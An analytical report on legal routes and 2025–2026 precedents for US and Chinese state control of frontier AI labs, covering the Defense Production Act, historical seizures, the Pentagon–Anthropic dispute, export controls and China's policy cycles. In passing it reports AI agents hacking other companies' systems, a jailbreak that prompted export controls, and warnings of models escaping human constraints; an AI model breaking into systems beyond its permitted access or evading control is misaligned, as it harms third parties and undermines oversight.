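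Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose what is in an application if a defense agency considers disclosure dangerous. A lab that keeps its methods as trade secrets files no application, so these orders don't affect it. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, controls or pays for, so a lab that builds a model with its own money can generally publish what it learned, subject to export controls.

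#### Contracts and shares

Procurement has few legal obstacles because the company consents. The government can offer money, classified work and early access to electricity or land, attach conditions, and cancel the contract later if it no longer suits the government. The law does limit these conditions. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS to adopt its views on prostitution in order to receive funding.

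To buy shares in an AI company, the government needs the company's agreement and a source of money or legal authority. A 1945 law also bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an arm of government unless Congress has specifically authorized it. Minority stakes like those the government took in 2025 and 2026 avoid that restriction. In June 2026, a Senate panel proposed guardrails and an oversight board for the Pentagon's stakes (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

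A company in serious trouble may accept almost any terms from the government. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded a stake of nearly 80% in the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had exceeded its authority, but awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan their shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the claim two years later. A frontier lab with plenty of investors has much more bargaining power than AIG had.

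None of these laws gives officials a general power to switch off a dangerous model. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security that power, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face.

### Railroads, atomic energy and steel

The federal government has taken over whole industries before, and the speed depended heavily on what Congress had already done.

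In August 1916, months before the United States entered the First World War, Congress used a clause in an army funding law to give the president power to take over transport systems in wartime. By the end of 1917 the railroads were badly congested. President Wilson issued a proclamation on December 26, and the government took possession on December 28. It kept most of the managers and crews, who now worked under the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo. Congress didn't settle the terms of compensation until March 1918, when it guaranteed the companies roughly their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. The government returned the railroads to the companies in March 1920.

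The government was able to take legal possession of the country's railroads in two days only because the statute had been in place for 16 months. Wilson still waited nearly nine months after the declaration of war to use it. A similar clause for AI labs would remove most of the legal work from the decision lag, but it would not help the government recognize sooner that it needed to act. The government would also need the existing researchers to stay, just as it had needed the railroad crews.

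Congress can take control of a technology after it has been developed, as it did with atomic energy. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a civilian commission took over from the army at the start of 1947. Much of the delay came from a fight over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The law created a state monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. It also made certain nuclear information secret, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

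Advocates of a national AI program like this model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build AGI. But in 1946 the government had built the bomb plants with public money and already owned them, so there were hardly any private owners to fight or pay. The leading AI labs, by contrast, have shareholders, cloud contracts and millions of customers.

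Congress can act in less than a year, though. It gave President Roosevelt broad war powers 11 days after Pearl Harbor, and it passed a $700 billion bank rescue in 2008 two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Both followed shocks that everybody could see, and an internal test result at a lab might not prompt Congress to act as quickly.

In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without a statute authorizing it. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on April 8 Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. The companies went to court that night. The next day, one judge refused to block the seizure, but another ruled against the government on April 29. An appeals court let the government keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered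 the case. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority for the seizure. By then, the government had held the mills for 55 days.

Truman had statutes that allowed some seizures, including the DPA of the time, but he hadn't met their conditions. The government's lawyers called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes, which put Truman in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. A president who seized an AI lab today might do somewhat better, because Congress has never voted on that question, but he would still have no statute authorizing the seizure.

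### Does the Defense Production Act permit nationalization?

People often claim that the Defense Production Act (DPA) already lets a president nationalize the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the more careful claim that a literal reading of the Act lets the government corner the supply of compute through its powers over contracts and distribution. She adds that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

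The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not let the government take ownership of an AI company. The original act had a separate title on requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The surviving titles let the government buy from a company and direct its deliveries. A court would find it hard to read a seizure power into Title I, because Congress had put that power in a different title and then dropped it.

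Whether the government can control a lab without owning it is a closer question. Officials could plausibly order a lab to sell the Pentagon its existing model before serving anyone else. An order to train a new model, or to remove restrictions from an existing one, is harder to defend legally, because the lab can argue that it doesn't supply that product and may add a free speech claim. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 made this argument public. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the law's role in it.

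The claim is strongest for compute. Chips are goods and cloud computing is a service, so Title I covers both. To control a material's general distribution, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could credibly make those findings about advanced chips. But using them to shut down every private training run would be extreme, and owners would demand compensation for idle data centers.

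Money also limits what the government can do. A Title III purchase program above $50 million needs an act of Congress unless that requirement is waived, which a declared national emergency allows. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for 2027, around 6% of OpenAI's implied value in 2025.

A pending House bill would narrow the law slightly by limiting priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and by setting rules for equity investments. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill in August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents declare emergencies readily, so the new condition would probably add a formal step but little delay.

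Two older laws come closer to nationalization than the DPA does. Under a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A similar military law applies only when war is under way or imminent. Lawmakers had factories in mind, and no court has decided whether a model counts as an "article" or a research lab as a "plant" under these laws. Even if they do, the laws provide for temporary possession with payment, and the owner keeps title.

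### Before a court rules

A president can gain control for a while even if the courts eventually rule against it. President Trump began imposing tariffs under the emergency economic powers law in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs within months, but the government kept collecting them from importers while it appealed. A year after they began, the Supreme Court held that the law doesn't authorize tariffs at all.

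To take control of an AI lab, a president could sign an emergency declaration, a priority order and an export restriction in one afternoon, then send officials to the lab's data centers. The outcome would depend first on how the company responded. It could sue within hours and ask a court to block the actions temporarily, as the steel companies did. It might also cooperate, because it needs permits and contracts from the same government or because its executives agree that the situation is dangerous. The Defense Production Act makes cooperation easier by protecting a company from damages for obeying an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

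According to the Cairo Review, a direct takeover would raise constitutional, liability, intellectual property and antitrust disputes that would take time to resolve. Slow litigation can help whichever side controls the lab in the meantime. The government may have to wait months for a final ruling if judges block the takeover at the outset, but it keeps the lab for those months if they let the takeover stand during the appeals.

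The government's eight weeks of control over the steel mills in 1952 mattered less than eight weeks of control over an AI lab might now. The steel companies got back the same mills they had lost. Officials who held an AI lab for that long could copy its weights and read its research notes, and the government would keep what it had learned even if a court ordered it to return them.

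## How far did the US government move toward control in 2025 and 2026?

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the US government took a stake in a chipmaker, banned the frontier lab Anthropic from federal work, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for nearly three weeks, and persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. It is not known to have bought shares in a frontier lab or told one what to train. Only three of the measures below were orders, and all three affected Anthropic.

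| Measure | Date | Kind | Step of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% stake in Intel | August 22, 2025 | Negotiated deal | Ownership, but of a supplier | No board seat |
| Ban on Claude across federal agencies, and on military contractors dealing with Anthropic | February 27, 2026 | Order | Integration, in reverse | A judge ruled it unlawful in August |
| Pentagon exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law | March 3 | Order | Integration, in reverse | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
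| Early government access to new models | June 2 | Voluntary | Visibility | Terms still confidential in September |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | Order | Conditions on release | Commerce withdrew them on June 30 |
| 5% of OpenAI for the government | Press reports on July 2 | Proposal | Ownership | No announced deal |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Voluntary | Visibility, mostly | First deadlines on December 31 |
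| Three bills on frontier AI | 2026 | Proposal | Visibility and conditions on release | None is law |

### Shares in suppliers, and an offer from OpenAI

On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan stayed, and on August 22 Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from chip subsidies that Intel was already due to receive. The deal gave the government very little control over Intel, because it got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

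The government had obtained far more control over US Steel two months earlier without paying anything. Nippon Steel of Japan needed approval to buy the company, and the government gave it in return for a golden share that lets the president veto plant closures or a move of the headquarters. Nvidia and AMD also needed the government's approval, to export certain chips to China. In August 2025 they agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from those sales in return for export licences, although export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

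The government's holdings have since grown to about 40 companies, none of which is known to be a frontier lab. Many of the early ones mine or process critical minerals.

OpenAI held early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company as political pressure on it rose, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that officials in Washington were asking whether ordinary Americans would benefit from the industry's huge valuations, and were also worried about misuse of advanced models. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation, 5% would have been worth about $25 billion, nearly three times what the government put into Intel.

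Neither side has announced a deal, and it isn't publicly known whether the talks failed or went quiet. The shares alone would have given officials little power, because the OpenAI Foundation controls the company. They might even have weakened the government's position, because an administration that owns part of OpenAI loses money when it blocks an OpenAI release and may gain when it blocks a rival's.

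### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human direction. The company had no technical way to enforce either ban, because once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Neither side disputed these facts, which appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

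In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to drop those as well. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop working with it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

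Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth went much further and banned any company doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The agencies that run federal purchasing and personnel cut off Claude the same day, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The Pentagon, which was using Claude in its work, gave itself six months to stop.

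The order came three days after the ultimatum, and the first shutdowns followed within hours. Much of the legal work came afterward. Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the reasons is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

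Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under a 2010 law on March 26, 27 days after the announcements. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond what the law allowed.
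- In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under a 2018 law. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to MeriTalk. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

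The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by any person. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that continuing to use Claude was a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major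 cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling also help Anthropic.

The Pentagon may currently remove Claude from its own systems and make contractors stop using it in their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling bars it from ordering contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. Hegseth originally wanted Claude without the two restrictions. Excluding Anthropic does not appear to have achieved this, since there is no report that the company has given them up.

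The government soon wanted Anthropic's product again. Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, on April 7 and briefed senior officials on it. By mid-April, Amodei was meeting White House officials about working together. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model.

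### Early access, then an emergency order

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before other users. The details are in a separate framework that the administration had not published by September 9, when advocacy groups wrote to the president asking him to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to the secrecy of the process more than to early access itself. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how long officials get with a model or what they may do if they find something alarming.

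In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models after a finding that alarmed officials. Anthropic had launched the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

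Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no licence, and it could hardly check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users overnight. Its older models stayed available.

| Event | Date | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches the models | June 9 | 0 |
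| Anthropic receives the order | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | 3 |
| Anthropic disables the models for all users | June 12, evening | 3 |
| A few US cybersecurity firms regain Mythos 5 | Week before the controls ended | About 2 weeks |
| Commerce withdraws the controls | June 30 | 21 |
| Fable 5 returns worldwide | July 1 | 22 |

A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, seems to have triggered the order. Officials have not published the date they learned of it. If someone found it after the launch, the government issued the order within three days of the discovery. The government could have taken longer, because US government testers had been working on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch and may have found the jailbreak then. The shutdown came hours after the order.

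Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, disputes the need for the directive. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had uncovered a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

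Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about GPT-5.5 is specific enough for others to check, and Commerce didn't publish any evidence against it. Anthropic's statement also conceded, as companies rarely do, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

The US government extended export controls to AI models and to access to them, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. Commerce combined a power over emerging technologies with a rule about military and intelligence users abroad, according to the security site HEAL Security. The controls were stricter in one respect than the Chinese proposal of October 2026, which would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's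 office wrote that the action looked like a significant new use of the law and raised questions for the whole industry.

The dispute ended in a negotiation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick announced on June 30 that Commerce had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that a licence was "no longer required". According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce those promises in court, but that may not matter much, because Commerce could send another letter as soon as it decided Anthropic had broken them.

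No court ruled on the June order. It came closer than any other measure in these two years to the kind of control that a fast-moving crisis would call for, but it depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, which complied within hours. It also gave the government only the power to stop activity. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving the models, except for foreign employees, who lost access to them.

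### The White House Accord

By September the administration was under pressure to take broader action. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

On September 29, Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies for lunch and left with a signed agreement, which he compared to a constitution. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run much of the industry's work, did not. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the signatories promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering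 other systems in unintended ways.

The companies also gained from the event, where Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly, despite local opposition and midterm elections five weeks away. Relations were already friendly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the problem of enforcement.

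On October 4, Trump announced a task force to follow up, the "Super Intelligence Force". He had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. As one of the vice chairs, Emil Michael now oversees a voluntary pact signed by Anthropic, which he had described as a hostile party in a March memorandum. The task force has 120 days, until around the end of January, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and its purposes include preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

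The original text had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
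- By the same date, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it has complied.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to make sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This covers a particular kind of accident, and the deadlines don't address whether a model is too dangerous to release or whether the company has protected its weights against theft.

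The companies choose and pay their auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The pledges remain voluntary. They might still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that break public promises to their customers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the task force's vice chairs. But the commission could punish a company only after it broke a promise, and a company could avoid that by promising less.

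The meetings may be more useful to the government than the pledges. At the December session, officials and companies also discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography and repeated the government's view that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. A standing group that is led by the intelligence director and includes the main labs should shorten the recognition lag somewhat, provided the companies share their worst news with it.

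### Soft nationalization or improvised bargaining?

One reading of these 16 months is that soft nationalization has begun. The government has gone from buying shares in a chipmaker to recalling a lab's best product, and companies have started to comply before being forced to. OpenAI offered the government a stake in the company, and six firms accepted auditors without a law requiring them. Anthropic's behavior also changed. It sued over the Pentagon's ban in March, but there is no report that it sued over the export order in June, and it had the models back within three weeks by making promises. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may well ask the White House before launching its next model, which would be a form of state control even without a signed order.

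The other reading is that officials were bargaining with whatever tools they had and ended up with little that lasts. The record of 2026 gives this view a lot of support. Hegseth threatened to ban Claude and to requisition it in the same meeting. His department wrote down its reasons after he announced the decision. Parts of the government were using a new Anthropic model within two months of the president's announcement that they would never deal with the company again. The June controls lasted 18 days. A coherent plan to bring AI under state control would probably have produced a rule, a budget or an office with legal powers. Instead there is a confidential framework, a set of pledges and a task force with a mandate to prevent overregulation.

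Whether the term "soft nationalization" fits depends partly on the definition. Under the R Street Institute's narrow definition, OpenAI's unfinished offer is the only case involving a lab that would have counted. Under the broader definition, the term plainly applies to releases, where the government went from asking for information to stopping a product, but it doesn't apply to research. Only the Pentagon seriously tried to change the terms on which a lab supplies its work, and Anthropic refused its demand, sued and has kept its restrictions.

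The bargaining view therefore fits the evidence better, although "without lasting authority" goes slightly too far. If the appeals court's September ruling survives a rehearing, it will outlast this administration and let any later defense secretary exclude an American lab on similar grounds. Commerce could also send another export letter faster than the first, because its lawyers have already found a legal basis and written the text, and no judge has found them wrong. That letter would be easier to challenge if it targeted a company with fewer foreign users and employees, or if a government official tried to use it to direct research instead of access.

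If a company sued instead of complying, the government would still have to defend its improvised use of a trade law. Congress could remove that legal uncertainty by passing a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

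The proposals differ mainly in how early the government steps in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest toward control of research. It would put government evaluators inside the labs, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, even in models a lab never sells.

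None of the three seems close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the summer of 2028.

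## Could China take control of its AI industry faster than the United States?

The case for yes usually rests on three claims:

1. Chinese officials have more power over companies than American officials do, and they can use most of it without a new law.
2. They face weaker courts, no opposition in the legislature or the press, and companies that rarely refuse an instruction.
3. They already reach the labs through regulators, party committees, state investors and local governments, so they wouldn't have to build a chain of command first.

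These claims are largely true, and they suggest that Beijing could bring its labs under control sooner than Washington could. But none of them concerns the recognition lag, the time a government takes to recognize that it needs to act.

### What China's leaders expect from AI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, makes the best case that China's leaders already take advanced AI seriously. It starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed the theory of general AI among its research goals. Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018 and asked scientists for disruptive breakthroughs. In 2020, the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new research institute devoted to general AI. Xi discussed AI again at the Politburo in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and that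 August the State Council's "AI+" plan set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown concludes that the party treats frontier research and mass adoption as parts of one strategy.

These documents show that the party wants leading general models. They are weaker evidence that it expects AI to overtake people soon, partly because the Chinese term that Jamestown translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan points this out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan. General-purpose AI has many uses but need not think like a person. Several of Jamestown's examples fit this meaning better. In December 2023, for instance, more than 120 companies competed over applications in a "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia.

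The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. But it has only one modest line on general AI, about exploring pathways toward it, and that year's government work report doesn't mention the subject. Costigan infers that officials see general AI as a goal for later in the decade. Some Chinese scholars would give it even less weight. Huang Ping, a public policy professor in Shenzhen, argued in September 2025 that China should aim for rough parity with the United States and concentrate on its strength in scaling up and selling existing technology (translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*). He doesn't speak for the leadership, and he was arguing against colleagues whose confidence in Chinese innovation he called blind.

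Then, on November 16, 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, ran an essay with a much starker warning. It said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people never intended and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version that *Qiushi* put online on November 27, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", kept the whole passage. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

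The idea of a runaway intelligence explosion has reached the Chinese Communist Party's most authoritative journal. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

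The essay is poor evidence that Beijing is thinking of taking over its labs. It is about global governance, and it proposes monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international cooperation. It says governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and it criticizes countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI. As jacquesthibs notes, it may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

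Officials will also depend on what the labs tell them. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Chinese companies now give jacquesthibs the impression that they believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Officials who share that outlook might hear that a model had started improving itself and see only a commercial success.

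### How news reaches the top

Even a well-informed agency has to get its information to someone who can act. In Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, local officials ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, mainly because they feared the political consequences. Once the central leadership decided to make the outbreak public, the country went into lockdown quickly. In *Agility Over Stability*, a study of how China regulates technology companies, Angela Zhang (2022) sees this as part of a general pattern in which the central leadership is powerful but badly informed, so it tends to act late and then forcefully.

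Wuhan may be a misleading guide, though, because a technical breakthrough is good news, and officials in Hangzhou or Beijing would be eager to claim credit for a local lab that had overtaken the Americans. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Xi was meeting technology founders by February 17. But the leadership heard about R1 at roughly the same time as everyone else. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer say they think the success of China's developers surprised its leaders.

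Four weeks is therefore a fair guess at the recognition lag for a Chinese success that the lab publishes. The lag would probably be longer for a result that the lab kept secret, and longer still for an accident, which everyone from the engineer to the provincial governor would have reasons to play down. If the breakthrough happened in California, Beijing would have to rely on spies and press reports.

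The US government has received at least one quick warning from inside the AI industry. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, alerted officials to the possible weakness in Fable 5 that led to the export controls of June 2026. Amazon had the technical knowledge, access to senior officials and little fear of bringing them bad news. A Chinese cloud company might give a similar warning, but it would be telling regulators about a danger they might be blamed for missing.

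### Four eras of Chinese AI policy

Once China's leaders do notice something, the direction of their response is hard to predict. Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | How leaders saw China's position | Leading agency | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, with a strong economy | Science Ministry | National AI plan, subsidies, few rules |
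| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in some fields, with a strong economy | Internet regulator (CAC) | Fines, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, with a weak economy | CAC and the state planner (NDRC) | Softer rules for generative AI |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Confident about AI, worried about the economy | Unsettled | Rapid adoption, labels on AI content, closer watch on DeepSeek |

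They think the dates follow a cycle. Chinese leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they think the country is technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best available test of how Beijing reacts to an American breakthrough. The release showed that China had fallen behind in a field where many in the party thought it had caught up, just as new US chip controls and protests against the COVID lockdowns added to the pressure. The CAC responded first with a draft rule in April 2023 that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no lab could have done. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder, and its second signatory, after the CAC, was the NDRC, which cares more about growth.

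Beijing took about eight months to settle its response to its biggest AI shock up to then, and it gave the labs more freedom than it had first planned. If leaders reacted the same way to an American lab automating its research, they would give Chinese labs money and chips and tell regulators to interfere less.

The cycle may not hold now. Singer and Sheehan base it on only a few turns, and in the first three eras the two causes they describe, confidence in AI and economic growth, pushed policy in the same direction. They note that the two have diverged since 2025. The measures of 2026 also fit the cycle only partly. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos led Beijing to guard its own AI more closely, so this time tighter rules followed a foreign breakthrough. But those rules put few new limits on the labs' work at home,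 which is roughly what the cycle would predict for a government that feels behind.

### Why the swings are so sharp

Zhang explains the speed of the swings with a model of how leaders, regulators, companies and the public deal with one another. She calls it HAPPY, for hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and "yelp", the last because ordinary people have to cry out before anyone hears them. It works like this:

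1. Leaders announce that they want an industry to grow. They are generalists and leave the details to the regulators.
2. The regulators see problems but don't want to be the ones obstructing a national priority. An anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has made them more cautious still. They do little and report little.
3. Companies lobby the top and play the agencies off against one another, while censorship muffles public complaints.
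4. A crisis makes the problem impossible to hide, and the leaders step in.
5. Every agency then rushes to prove its loyalty and enlarge its powers, with few courts to restrain it, and enforcement overshoots.

American regulators are more independent and have to defend their actions in court, so US policy changes more slowly. In Zhang's account, the hierarchy that lets Chinese leaders mobilize every agency at once also keeps them uninformed until late, so she doesn't present either system as simply better.

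In the DigiChina forum, Zhang highlights the current five-year plan's call for "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. She had already warned, in The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, that today's lax approach to AI could lead to a regulatory crisis later. Waiting for visible harm works tolerably well for food delivery, where the harm builds up over years, but it is much riskier for AI, which might improve faster than officials can respond.

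### The platform crackdown

Zhang based her theory on the crackdown that began in 2020, the best-documented case of the Chinese government turning against the country's leading technology companies.

China's central bank was drafting tighter rules for financial technology companies in 2018. The most important of them was Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, which ran a payment app and a huge lending business. Ant called itself a technology company to avoid being regulated like a bank, and by the autumn of 2020 it was about to hold the world's largest stock-market listing. On October 24, Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech in Shanghai attacking China's financial regulation. Things then moved very fast:

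- On October 31, a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that financial businesses of the same kind should face the same rules, whatever they called themselves.
- On November 2, four regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives.
- On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted the listing.
- On December 11, the Politburo made stronger antitrust enforcement a priority.
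- On December 24, the antitrust authority opened an investigation into Alibaba.
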